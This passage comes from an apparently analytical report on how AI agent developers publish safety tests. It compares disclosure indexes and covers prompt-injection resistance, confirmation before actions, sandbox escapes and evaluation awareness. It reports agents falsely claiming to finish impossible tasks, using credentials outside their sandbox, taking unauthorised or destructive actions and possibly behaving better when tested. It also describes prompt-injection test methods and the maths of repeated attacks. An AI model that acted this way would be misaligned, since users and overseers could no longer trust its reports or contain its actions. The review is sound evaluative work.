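The pattern of disclosure fits this explanation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google account for 10 of the 30 products, including all three of the credited products on the list. However, control of the model can't be the whole explanation. Only two of OpenAI's five products in the Index were credited. The Chinese developers also run their own models, and none of their five agents was credited, although some have research papers on their ability to operate computers.

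Divided responsibility also makes a complete evaluation difficult, but a useful partial one is still possible. HubSpot can't test every agent its customers might create, but it could test its own templates with invented customer records and prompt injections, then publish the results. Customers would then have a starting point for testing their own changes.

Because so many agents share a few models, evaluators can concentrate on those models, and a flaw they find may be relevant to many products. But a problem in one model could also affect every product that depends on it. Developers would still have to test their own products' tools and permissions.

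### Compliance certificates and selective reporting

Enterprise software companies tend to define safety as compliance and data security. HubSpot, for example, cites SOC 2, an auditing standard for how companies protect customers' data, and European privacy law and American rules on health information. Only 5 of the 30 agents had no documented compliance standards, but 25 had no published results from internal safety tests.

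An audit against these standards can provide relevant information, such as whether only authorised people and programs have access to a customer database. But an agent needs authorised access to do its job, so an attack that works through the agent can get past controls that would stop an outsider. A company could pass its audit every year without anyone testing whether a hidden instruction in an email can make its agent export the database.

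Enterprise platforms also leave many safety decisions to customers. Seven of the 13 describe guardrails that customers can set up but document no sandboxing or other containment. Their developers may see agent safety as something the customer configures. Corporate buyers probably ask for certificates and rarely for agent test results, but the Index reviews documents, so it contains no evidence about what buyers request.

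Staufer and colleagues also suspect selective reporting. They note that developers have published capability benchmarks for nine agents, often without any safety results. They describe this as a weaker form of "safety washing", in which companies publicise broad safety principles but withhold the evidence. Leon Staufer told the University of Cambridge that such frameworks "sound reassuring" but that developers publish little of the empirical evidence needed to understand the risks.

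The counts suggest that selective reporting applies to a minority of agents. Nine agents had capability results and five had internal safety results, so between four and nine had capability results without safety results. At least 16 agents, most of the Index, had neither, so their developers were not publishing flattering test results while hiding worrying ones. Selective reporting is a more convincing explanation of how developers describe their products in general, since they share far more about features than about safety.

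### What a search of public documents can miss

The Index cannot detect unpublished tests, which matters most for enterprise platforms. Companies sometimes share security reports with customers who sign a confidentiality agreement, and such a report would count as "None found" in the Index. Buyers of enterprise agents may therefore know more about the agents' safety than the 66% rate of empty safety fields suggests, but the public would not.

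The search covered documentation in English and Chinese, so it could have missed material in other languages. Staufer and colleagues also say they may have overlooked agents that met their criteria. They accept corrections through the website, which has an updated version of the 2025 edition with the same cut-off date.

That date was almost a year ago, and a new count could differ. For example, Anthropic's recent system cards include separate prompt injection tests that are closer to tests of particular products than the section for which Claude Code received credit. Anyone repeating the count would have to decide whether a chapter in a model's system card is enough, or whether the developer must test the product with the scaffold, permissions and default settings that its customers use.

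## Other counts of published safety testing

Reviews with other samples and rules also find that few developers publish safety test results. Casper and colleagues compiled the 2024 AI Agent Index, which covered 67 agents. The research firm SemiAnalysis looked for safety results for 857 models from nine Chinese developers, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they disclose about their main AI model. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (Ng, Han and colleagues, 2026) checked the public documentation of 12 agent systems for one safety feature.

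| Review | Unit and sample | Rule for a "yes" | Date | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Index, 2024 edition | 67 agents | Public information on an internal safety evaluation | December 2024 | 5 (7.5%) |
| Same | 67 agents | Public information on an external safety evaluation | December 2024 | 6 (9%) |
| Staufer and colleagues | 30 agents | Published results of internal safety tests | December 2025 | 5 (17%) |
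| Same | 13 agents at a frontier level of autonomy | Agent-specific safety evaluation | December 2025 | 4 (31%) |
| Wan and colleagues | 13 companies, one model each | Risk tests before release, with results published at release | 2025 | 4 (31%) |
| SemiAnalysis, via China Economic Review | 857 model releases | Safety result that matches a specific model | September 2026 | 31 (3.6%) |
| Same | 857 model releases | The same, published by launch | September 2026 | 9 (1.1%) |
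| Ng and colleagues | 12 agent systems | Documented evidence check before a task counts as finished | August 2026 | 2 (17%) |

The two rates of 4 of 13 match by coincidence. One counts agents and the other counts companies, and only OpenAI and Anthropic have a "yes" in both.

### Why the 2024 and 2025 Index figures do not show a trend

Casper and colleagues found a public safety policy for 13 of their 67 agents (19.4%), more than twice the share with either kind of safety evaluation. A policy is easier to get credit for because one policy can cover all of a developer's agents. Google DeepMind had three systems in the sample, so a single policy could count three times. Developers published other information more often, with public documentation for about 70% of the agents and public code for 49%.

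Five agents had a published internal safety evaluation in 2024, and Staufer and colleagues found results from internal safety tests for five in 2025. The share rose from 7.5% to 17% only because the second sample was less than half the size of the first. The two teams chose their agents so differently that the figures can't show whether publication of safety evaluations has increased or stalled.

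The 2024 sample included robots, scientific research agents, 18 academic projects, and a few systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released to the public. Most of the systems with formal, published safety tests came from a few large companies. If all five internal evaluations were of company products, leaving out the academic projects would have raised the 2024 share to 10.2% (5 of 49).

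Other changes worked in the opposite direction. In 2024, the researchers excluded IBM watsonx because they judged that it was not meaningfully more agentic than ChatGPT running GPT-4o. They also excluded most frameworks for building agents. The 2025 edition includes watsonx and 12 other enterprise platforms, and this group has the largest share of empty safety fields. Adding them probably lowered the 2025 rate, but measuring the effect would require applying the later rules to the 2024 market.

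External testing is also hard to compare between 2024 and 2025. The 2025 count is either three or seven of the 30 agents (10% or 23%), depending on how much detail is required. The 2024 figure was 9%, so the share either barely changed or more than doubled.

The sample changed because Casper and colleagues had found agents so varied that they advised later surveys to narrow their scope, for example by requiring more agency or a larger expected impact on society. Staufer and colleagues' criteria require both. This gave the 2025 edition more detail on the products that matter most, but prevented a comparison with the year before.

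### Chinese model releases

SemiAnalysis covered models that Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.AI, MiniMax and StepFun released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found no safety disclosure for 813 of the 857 releases. Another 31 had a safety result that matched the model, but 22 of those results came out only after launch. The remaining 13 presumably had some safety disclosure but no result that a reader could connect to the release.

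The 3.6% figure is for models, not agents. A developer could publish a safety test of an agent but nothing about the model inside it, or the reverse, so the figure is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of Chinese agents with a published evaluation.

The rate also depends on counting every release equally. The nine companies released about 95 models each, and many were probably smaller or slightly altered versions of another model. If a company tested only the largest of ten related models and published the results, it would have a rate of 10% under SemiAnalysis's rule, even though it had published results for the model that probably matters most.

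A single rate for nearly six years also can't show whether disclosure has improved. The sample contains only Chinese developers, so we can't infer from it how American developers would do under the same rule. As with the AI Agent Index, companies may have run tests they kept private.

### Companies' disclosures about their main models

Wan and colleagues avoid the problem of minor releases by choosing one flagship model per company, such as OpenAI's o3 or Google's Gemini 2.5. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators. These cover the data and computing power used to build the model, the model itself, and what happens after release. Only a few concern safety tests:

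| What the company disclosed | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, at release | 12 |
| The risks it considered | 9 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risks | 5 |
| Results of pre-release risk tests, at release | 4 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |

The four companies with risk results were AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI. IBM was the only one that published enough for an outsider to repeat the tests. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies publish capability results because these help sell the model, while risk results could expose the companies to lawsuits. This is plausible, but the scores alone can't establish the companies' motives.

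The average total score was 40.69 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024 and close to the 37 of 2023. Much of the drop could come from changes in the method rather than from companies becoming more secretive. Only 9 of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and the researchers made several of the others stricter. For example, a company no longer earns a point for saying that its language model is capable of "text generation".

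The sample changed too. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered for the first time, with scores between 14 and 32. Without them, the 2025 average would have been about 49:

(13 × 40.69 − 26 − 32 − 14 − 14) ÷ 9 ≈ 49

According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 30% of the companies that the team contacted agreed to prepare a report on their own disclosures, down from 74% the year before. Companies that prepare their own reports tend to score higher.

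Some of the decline still looks real. Of the nine companies scored in both years, seven had lower scores in 2025 and two (IBM and Writer) had higher ones. Mistral's score fell by 37 points, but it prepared its own report in 2024 and did not in 2025, so lower cooperation may explain part of the drop. Meta and Amazon both prepared reports in both years, yet Meta's score fell by 29 points and Amazon's by only 2. Stricter indicators applied to both companies, so they are unlikely to explain all of Meta's drop. In a few cases, a company stopped publishing information. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power, energy and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025.

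None of this shows that companies published fewer safety tests than before, because the total score mostly reflects other subjects. A company could lose 20 points on training data and usage statistics while publishing the same risk results.

Wan and colleagues also give a rough idea of how much a document search can miss. After they sent companies their initial scores, replies and corrections raised the average by 9.71 points, partly because the companies disclosed new information. For the six companies that had not prepared a report, the team ran an AI agent alongside its human searchers. The agent found additional information on an average of 13 indicators per company, and the people found more than the agent on 8. Most of what the human searchers missed was about how the model is used after release, and that information is scattered over many pages. Published safety results are probably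 harder to overlook because they are usually in a few long documents. But the developers of only 36% of the agents in the 2024 AI Agent Index replied to its researchers, and even fewer replied in 2025, so both editions could be missing a few published evaluations.

### Evidence that a task is finished

Ng and colleagues, who did not look for test results, argue that the scaffold should enforce safety while the agent runs, because training the model cannot guarantee it. Their proposal includes an evidence check. When an agent reports that it has finished a task, the scaffold accepts the report only if the record of the run contains proof that a program can verify without trusting the model.

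For a software repair, the proof would be the change to the file, a run of the developer's test suite, its result, and an identifier that links the change to that result. For the flight-booking agent described earlier, looking up the reservation in the database would be enough. The model's own explanation of its work does not count as proof.

Two of the 12 systems document such a check: GitHub Copilot's coding agent and the baseline system for OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use. The baseline is not a product, so only 1 of the 11 products qualifies. Devin, Aider, Continue.dev and Anthropic's computer use tool have a partial check. Counting these would raise the rate from 2 of 12 to 6 of 12, so the result depends heavily on how strictly a reviewer reads the rule.

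Most systems already collect the material that a check would need. Eleven record tool output and nine record file changes, but users usually have to review these records themselves. Copilot's check relies largely on automated tests that the customer has written, so it gives little protection if those tests are poor.

The 2 of 12 figure counts agents with a documented evidence check, so it is not a second estimate of how many have a published safety evaluation. Staufer and colleagues credited Claude Code with a safety evaluation, but it has no documented evidence check. GitHub Copilot has one but is not in their sample. An evidence check also cannot establish that an agent did no harm while doing the task. Ng and colleagues accept that preventing destructive actions requires a control that acts beforehand, such as a sandbox or human approval.

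The audit has a small sample and scores only what the documentation describes, so it could miss a check that a developer never wrote about. The auditors also designed the category to support their own proposal. Still, the audit covers agents and is more recent than either edition of the AI Agent Index. Its main finding is easy to verify because the auditors published their scoring of each system.

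### Which differences look real

The gap between 31% for Wan and colleagues and 3.6% for SemiAnalysis is at least partly due to counting different units. A company that publishes risk results for its flagship model adds one "yes" out of 13 in the first count, but one out of 857 in the second. Timing also matters, since requiring results by launch reduces SemiAnalysis's own rate by more than two thirds. The timing rule may also explain why Wan and colleagues gave Google no credit for its risk tests of Gemini 2.5, while Staufer and colleagues, who accepted anything public by the end of the year, credited the related Gemini 2.5 Computer Use.

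The low rate for Chinese developers probably isn't only a result of the counting rule. Wan and colleagues scored two Chinese companies, and neither had published risk results at release. None of the five Chinese agents in the 2025 AI Agent Index had an agent-specific evaluation. The samples are tiny and their companies overlap, but neither result depends on counting hundreds of minor releases.

The difference between capability and safety results is the best supported, because it appears within single reviews that used the same sample and reviewers for both. Wan and colleagues found capability results from 12 companies and risk results from 4. Staufer and colleagues found capability benchmarks for nine agents and internal safety results for five. The gap is much wider for models than for agents, perhaps because nearly all major model developers publish benchmark scores, while most agent developers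 publish no scores at all.

Safety policies are also more common than safety results. This was true of agents in 2024, and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) suggests that policies have continued to grow. It reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached in the US and EU, but that the frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds and independent audits.

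## The published evaluations: what developers tested and found

Staufer and colleagues credited four agents with an agent-specific evaluation, but the documents they counted range from a long report with many safety scores to one with none. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) covers an agent that can research a topic on the web, operate a remote browser, run code in a terminal and read accounts such as Google Drive. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, first appeared in the *Addendum to o3 and o4-mini system card* (2025), an eight-page supplement to the card for its underlying model. Google's five-page *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) describes a model that controls a web browser. Claude Code has no card of its own, and Anthropic's tests of Claude as an agent are in the cards for its models.

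| Agent | What the developer tested | Agent risks covered by tests | Outside testers named |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent | The model alone for prompt injection; a near-final product for biological misuse | Harmful tasks, prompt injection, missing confirmations, sharing private data | Several on biology; unnamed security firms on prompt injection |
| Codex | The model in a coding environment | Malware requests, prompt injection, false claims of completion | None |
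| Claude Code | Claude models with coding and computer tools | Malicious use, prompt injection and, in newer cards, breaking out of limits | METR and AISI, for the newest model |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | Mostly the parent model, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Three risks described in words, with no scores | None for safety |

Google's card, one of the four credited documents, contains no safety results for the agent. A passage introduced as the results of some internal safety evaluations instead describes three kinds of risk: deliberate misuse (including prompt injection), accidents such as clicking the wrong button, and the release of harmful or private content. For safety scores, Google refers readers to the tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model. The five-page card does include the agent's scores on three capability benchmarks, including 69.0% on a set of web tasks called Online-Mind2Web.

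Google also left the model out of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, because the model can only control browser and mobile interfaces. That may be reasonable for the risks in the framework, but an agent with only a browser can still cause other harm, such as sending a medical record to the wrong person.

### Carrying out harmful tasks

The simplest agent safety test checks whether the agent refuses requests that break the developer's rules. The tester writes the requests, gives the agent the tools it would need to carry them out, and has a person or another model grade each attempt. The score is usually the share of requests the agent refused.

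ChatGPT Agent refused 98.5% of tasks that would invade someone's privacy and 97% of forbidden financial tasks such as gambling. It refused only 89% of high-stakes financial tasks such as transferring money between accounts, compared with 98% for the o3 version of Operator, OpenAI's earlier browser agent. OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing both figures, even though the newer product did worse.

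For Codex, OpenAI concentrated on requests to write malware and used two sets of test cases. A program generated the larger set, which included ambiguous requests, and the company's policy experts picked the smaller "golden set" by hand. The model refused 97% of the requests in the larger set and 98% in the golden set. Four months later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 system card* (2025) reported that a new model, GPT-5-Codex, refused 100% of the requests in the golden set.

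The refusal rate on harmful requests is hard to interpret without the rate on harmless ones, because an agent that refused everything would score 100%. This matters for malware because low-level system software uses many of the same techniques. OpenAI says it trained Codex to avoid needless refusals, but neither addendum gives a rate for them.

Anthropic's tests of malicious use now cover more kinds of activity. Its September 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5.1 lists tests of malicious coding agents, malicious computer use, and influence operations that the model runs by itself. Results from the card's ordinary conversation tests were mixed. Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models had, so scores from one Claude release don't reliably predict scores for the next.

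### Resisting prompt injection

A prompt injection test starts with a harmless request from the user, such as summarising a web page. The tester plants an instruction in the page, a file or the output of a tool, lets the agent work, and checks whether it did what the planted text demanded. How well an agent does depends on what the instruction asks for and how the tester wrote it. ChatGPT Agent's results show how much:

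| Test | ChatGPT Agent resisted | Operator (o3) resisted |
|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant instructions or data theft on computer-generated examples, text browser | 99.5% | Not given |
| Irrelevant instructions based on attacks by human testers, visual browser | 95% | 89% |
| Leaking data already in the conversation, visual browser | 78% | 80% |
| Finding private data and then leaking it, visual browser | 67% | 75% |

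OpenAI's results look much better in the top row than in the bottom one, so quoting either row alone would be accurate but incomplete. In the hardest test, the attack succeeded about one time in three. That test is the closest to the hidden email instruction described earlier, in which the agent has to search an inbox before it can forward anything.

OpenAI notes that these scores cover only the model's behaviour, without the product's full set of defences. ChatGPT Agent launched with automated monitors, requests for confirmation and a "watch mode", which pauses the agent if the user looks away while it is logged in to a sensitive site such as a bank. OpenAI also switched off ChatGPT's memory for the agent and limited what its terminal could download. The finished product should therefore resist more attacks than the model does alone, but the card doesn't give a figure. The failure rate in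 the hardest test would fall from 33% to 3.3% if the other defences stopped 90% of the attacks that got past the model, and to 16.5% if they stopped half.

Codex ignored 98% of the injected instructions in its developer's test. Some were meant to make the agent abandon its task, and others told it to take a specific action later, such as giving "HACKED!" as its final answer. An agent that gives this answer has followed an instruction that didn't come from its user, so the test measures something important. But a model might be more likely to print a harmless word than to hand over a company's source code, or less likely if it has seen many similar tests.

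The first version of Codex also had a strong defence outside the model. It ran in a container with no internet access, so an attacker who took it over could not make it send code anywhere. By September 2025, people could run Codex on their own computers, and users could let the cloud version reach chosen websites or the whole internet. OpenAI wrote that customers had asked for this and understood the risks, and that web access gave attackers more places to hide instructions. GPT-5-Codex scored 98% on OpenAI's test, the same as before, but the scores do not reflect that some users had by then removed the barrier that made a successful attack mostly harmless.

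In its June 2026 card, Anthropic also reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt injection benchmark from an outside security company, Gray Swan. An outside benchmark helps readers compare models and makes it harder for a developer to choose only attacks that its model can resist.

### One attempt and many

Recent figures from OpenAI provide a measured success rate for the earlier calculation about multiple attempts. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that direct attacks, in which the user tries to override the model's instructions, succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol about 0.05% of the time. Indirect attacks, hidden in material that reaches the model through a tool, succeeded 3.77% of the time. The indirect rate is more relevant to agents because much of their work involves reading such material.

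Suppose an attacker plants many such instructions where an agent will find them. If each attempt has the same 3.77% chance of success, and the result of one attempt has no bearing on the next, then the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − 0.0377)^k

| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.8% |
| 10 | 32% |
| 50 | 85% |
| 100 | 98% |

This result depends heavily on the assumption that attempts are independent. The 3.77% is an average over different test environments, and the same average could arise if the model were always vulnerable in 3.77% of situations and immune in the rest. In that case, an attacker limited to one situation would have a 3.77% chance of success after 100 attempts, the same as after one. A real attacker might also do better than the formula suggests by learning from failed attempts and changing the wording. To settle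 this, a developer has to run many attempts in each scenario and publish the success rate after one, ten and a hundred. TechRepublic also cautions that the percentages describe OpenAI's test environments and are not the probability of a breach in real use.

### Asking before consequential actions

An L4 agent on Feng and colleagues' scale should stop for approval before anything consequential, so a test of whether it does so comes close to testing the autonomy level itself. The tester sets up tasks that lead to such an action, for example a purchase or an email, and checks whether the agent asks the user first. OpenAI reports the result as recall:

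confirmation recall = (relevant actions before which the agent asked) ÷ (all relevant actions)

ChatGPT Agent's recall was 91.0%, about the same as Operator's. OpenAI says the true figure is higher because the test wrongly counted many cases as failures. Recall was higher for the actions OpenAI considers critical: 100% for completing financial transactions and for changing permissions on documents, and 99.9% for sending high-stakes messages.

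Recall doesn't measure needless questions. An agent that asked before every click would score 100%, and its user would probably soon stop reading the requests. A tester could also report the share of requests that concerned a consequential action, but the card doesn't include this figure.

Confirmation also protects only against actions the user doesn't want, such as a mistaken purchase or an action caused by a stranger's attack. ChatGPT Agent failed to refuse about 11% of high-stakes financial tasks. It would presumably have asked for confirmation before completing many of them, but a user with bad intentions would approve the transfer they had requested.

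Google uses a similar safeguard but hasn't published a score for it. According to the card for Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, Google trained the model to follow a developer's instructions to ask before high-stakes actions, and a separate monitor also requires confirmation for payments, messages and changes to files. *Computer use*, Google's current documentation, describes a safety system that can mark each proposed action as allowed, blocked or in need of confirmation. The customer's application then carries out the action, so whether anyone sees a confirmation request depends partly on how the customer wrote that application. However, Google's terms for the 2.5 model prohibit developers from bypassing a required confirmation.

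### Destructive mistakes and false reports

An agent can also cause harm by accident. OpenAI's system card for ChatGPT Agent mentions buying the wrong product and typing private information into an online form. OpenAI staff tested the second risk by hand on eight tasks, and the agent passed them all. This is reassuring but weak evidence, since an agent that failed 31% of the time would still pass eight independent tasks about 5% of the time.

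In the first Codex addendum, the sandbox was the main protection against destroying data. The agent could reach only the project it was working on, in a temporary container, and users could review its changes before accepting them. OpenAI listed accidental file deletion as a problem that would arise if Codex ran on the user's own computer, but did not test how often it would happen. Codex now runs on users' computers, normally inside a sandbox. In the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a later model, OpenAI treats data destruction as a risk in its own right and describes training the model to avoid it.

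In a test of this risk, a programmer with half-finished edits in a project might ask the agent to tidy up the folder. The tester would create the project, record which changes belong to the programmer, run the agent and compare the files afterwards. The agent would fail if the edits were gone, even if the folder looked neat.

The first Codex addendum reports that in early tests, Codex often claimed to have completed impossible tasks, such as changing code that didn't exist. OpenAI built flawed coding environments, such as ones with a missing file or a different project from the one the user described, and checked whether the agent admitted that it couldn't do the task. It did so 15% of the time before special training and 85% of the time afterwards.

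In these artificial cases, Codex still did not correctly report the problem in about one impossible task in seven. A user who hands over a long job and reads only the final message is more likely to miss this than one who reviews every change, so the failure gets more serious as autonomy increases. The addendum for GPT-5-Codex four months later includes no score for this test, although OpenAI had written that it expected further improvement.

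OpenAI has since run broader tests of damage. In September 2026, it reported in the card for GPT-6 Astra that, in realistic browsing and workplace environments, the model was significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take harmful actions such as making unauthorised transactions or losing data. OpenAI's shorter safety overview for Astra also lists gaining excessive access among the behaviours that became less common.

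### Acting outside permitted limits

An agent may complete its task by using something it was never given permission to use, such as a password it finds. To test for this, the developer gives the agent a task in a sandbox with a deliberate weakness. The agent can do what it can within the sandbox, report that it is stuck, or use the weakness to get out. Getting out requires little skill, so the test mostly measures whether the agent respects a limit that it could ignore.

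Anthropic tested whether Claude Mythos 5.2, which it released in November 2026, would use credentials or files from outside the sandbox. The model did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5 in June, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Opus 5.5, another recent Claude model, did so in 3.3%. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, also reports that the new model is less likely to escape in controlled tests.

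The fall from 39% to 3.1% is far too large to be due to chance in a test of any reasonable size. The difference between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is one scenario in 500 and means very little. Part of the improvement may also appear only in tests, since suspicion of being tested appeared more often in Mythos 5.2's outputs than in those of other recent Claude models.

The 3.1% figure is roughly the rate at which Claude breaks its limits when someone has configured the sandbox badly. It is not the rate in ordinary work, because most real sandboxes don't have a gap left open for the agent. If the rate carried over, a company that ran 1,000 sessions with such a gap could expect the agent to use something it shouldn't have in about 31 of them.

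Mythos 5 had the best score on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark in June, yet it went outside its limits in more than a third of these scenarios. Resisting injected instructions and staying within the limits of a task are evidently separate skills, so an agent shouldn't be judged by only one kind of test.

The result also applies to more people than the name suggests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable, the version open to everyone, adds stronger safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Those safeguards might stop some of the behaviour in the sandbox test, but Anthropic designed them for users with bad intentions, and an agent can take a shortcut through someone else's files even when its user means no harm.

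### How outside testers took part

Developers' reports often include work by other organisations. The ChatGPT Agent card includes the most such work, nearly all of it about whether the agent could help someone create a biological weapon. As a precaution, OpenAI had decided to treat the agent as highly capable in biology, so its policy required extra safeguards.

Sixteen people with biosafety-related doctorates attacked a pre-release version of the agent through its normal web interface, with its tools and early versions of its safeguards in place. Of their 179 submissions, 16 exceeded OpenAI's internal risk thresholds. OpenAI either fixed these or decided on review that the content was allowed. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, spent 40 hours testing the agent and found three ways past some, but not all, of its layers of defence. Using private information such as the monitoring model's reasoning,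 the UK's AI Security Institute found seven attacks that worked across many harmful requests. OpenAI patched all seven.

These tests used something close to the real product, and the number of testers or attacks is stated. Several security firms also attacked ChatGPT Agent using prompt injection, the risk most specific to agents, but OpenAI doesn't name the firms or say how often their attacks succeeded. The card therefore gives the most information about a danger that an ordinary chatbot also poses. AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent*, an independent review of the card, also focuses on dangerous capabilities and concludes that the agent performs similarly to earlier models such as o3.

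A test of a whole product can give misleading results if the product changes during testing. The card reports that ChatGPT Agent seemed to change while the biosecurity group SecureBio was testing it. The agent stopped working through long chains of searches and code and began to answer after a single step of about 15 seconds. Its scores on two of SecureBio's tests dropped below o3's. SecureBio noticed the change because its staff were running the tests by hand. An automated test might have recorded the low scores as the agent's true ability.

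The Codex addenda name no outside testers of the agent. Staufer and colleagues list Codex among the agents with documented third-party testing, though this may refer to tests of the models it is based on. Google names no outside safety testers either, but a company called Browserbase measured how well Gemini 2.5 Computer Use completes web tasks.

For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's card includes a summary by METR (2026) of the tests it ran before release. METR wrote the first draft, Anthropic could review and edit it, and METR approved the final text. METR was not paid for the work. Its observations date from 23 September, almost seven weeks before the release, and cover an early version of the model, which METR accessed through the API. METR found the model substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, and examined whether it could automate AI research. These observations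 are about capability, so a company deciding whether to let Claude Code run unattended can learn little from them about what the agent might break.

### More agent tests, still inside model reports

Developers now publish tests of many more agent behaviours than they did in mid-2025. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists the contents of Anthropic's latest system card, where these tests extend beyond the chapter on agentic safety. The alignment chapter, which concerns whether the model behaves as intended, has sections on impossible tasks, sandbox escapes and publishing harmful material to the public libraries from which programmers download code. Someone who read only the agentic safety chapter would miss the sandbox result.

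According to Digital Applied's *Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* (2026), the June 2026 card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 has 319 pages. A small business choosing a coding agent is unlikely to read it.

Nearly all of this material is still in reports about models rather than products. OpenAI released its tests of the first Codex models as supplements to the o3 and GPT-5 system cards, and *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) did the same for GPT-5.2-Codex in December. OpenAI's workplace tests of GPT-6 Astra are in that model's card. Google began with a separate model for computer use but has since made computer use a tool within Gemini 3.x and Gemini 4. Of these reports, the ChatGPT Agent card from July 2025 is still the clearest example of one about a product.

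Some of this makes sense, since a finding like Mythos 5's 39% is relevant to every product that runs on the model. The Codex documents also combine the two approaches better than most. In the card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI describes how the sandbox works on each operating system, including an experimental sandbox for Windows, so readers at least know the default conditions. But these descriptions aren't part of the test scores. OpenAI explains that users can approve commands outside the sandbox, but its addenda give no separate injection score for an agent running that way.

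### What a reader can check

A reader who wants to apply a published result to their own use of an agent needs to know what was switched on during the test, how much the agent could do without asking, how many cases there were and what the failures looked like. The documents from 2025 provide these unevenly:

| Document | Configuration during safety tests | Autonomy setting during tests | Number of cases | Failures |
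|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Agent card | Model only for prompt injection; product for much of the biology testing | Confirmations and watch mode described, but not test by test | Given for manual and biology tests | Rates, with few examples |
| First Codex addendum | Coding environment; the product had no internet access | User reviews the finished work | Not given | Rates, and one failure described in detail |
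| GPT-5-Codex addendum | Coding environment; product defaults described separately | User can approve commands outside the sandbox | Not given | Rates |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use card | Not given | Confirmations described in general | Not given | Possible failures only |

Google's omission is the hardest to excuse, because its own card says that tests of computer use are sensitive to the agent's environment and instructions. The card refers readers to a separate document on the capability tests, which specifies the software environment, the sampling settings, the agent functions Google disabled and the sentences it deleted from the system prompt. Google provides no comparable detail for its safety claims. Its launch post, *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model*, says the company trained safety features into the model to address misuse, unexpected behaviour and prompt injection, but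 customers have to take this on trust.

Missing case counts matter less for some scores than for others. If ChatGPT Agent's 99.9% for high-stakes messages is a simple share, it must come from at least 667 cases, because a single failure in a smaller set would round to a lower figure. The 67% in the hardest prompt injection test could come from two successes in three cases or 670 in 1,000. The test presumably had far more than three cases, but the comparison with Operator's 75% depends on the actual number.

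The reports also rarely include a pass mark. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Agent with a score of 67% in that test, and the card doesn't include the score that would have delayed the launch. Mowshowitz makes the same complaint about a biology test in the Mythos 5.2 card, asking what higher score would have triggered the next level of safeguards. Without a pass mark, readers can see whether a score rose or fell but not whether the developer considered it good enough.

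### Reasons for withholding details

OpenAI left out the details of the prompt injection attacks on ChatGPT Agent, and its fixes for them, "to avoid providing a roadmap for future attackers". It withheld parts of its internal report on biological safeguards for similar reasons. The concern about future attackers is fair because an attack that works on one agent may work on others that run on the same model, and their developers may not have fixed it yet.

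Publishing test questions can also spoil the test. ChatGPT Agent can browse the web, and OpenAI notes that a model that finds the answers online may score well without having the ability being tested. SecureBio keeps two of its biology benchmarks private. Another reason to withhold results, which developers are less likely to give in a system card, is that a poor score looks bad when a competitor has published none. Google published no injection rate for its browser model, so the press had no figure to report.

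Critics object that developers withhold more than these reasons justify. Staufer and colleagues' complaint about selective reporting also applies to the longest reports. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) writes that the Mythos 5.2 card shows a serious effort by Anthropic to measure whether the model detects that it is being tested, but that Anthropic disclosed the results incompletely and hardly estimated how this affects the model's behaviour. Anthropic does discuss the limits of its disclosure elsewhere, including in a section of its August *Risk Report* (2026) on the scope of its redactions.

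The critics are right about most of the missing details. An attacker could use the text of a successful injection, but would gain almost nothing from learning that a test had 400 cases or that watch mode was off. The success rate for each type of attack is more sensitive because it shows where an agent is weakest. OpenAI published those rates for ChatGPT Agent anyway, including the 67% rate.

OpenAI has also reported a sensitive test properly. It compared people who had ChatGPT Agent with people who had only search engines and similar resources, to find out whether the agent would help beginners answer questions about creating two biological threats. The card gives the size of every group (between 33 and 48), the average scores with their margins of error, and the smallest effect the study could reliably detect. OpenAI has more reason for secrecy about biological weapons than about the number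 of web pages it used to test a browser agent.

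## Outside tests and incident reports

Even when a developer publishes no safety results, other people can test its models and report what goes wrong. Outside testers can also run the same test on every company's models, which makes the scores easier to compare than figures from separate system cards. But most of these tests cover models rather than finished agents, and one of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved a system that was never for sale.

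### Cheating on ordinary tasks

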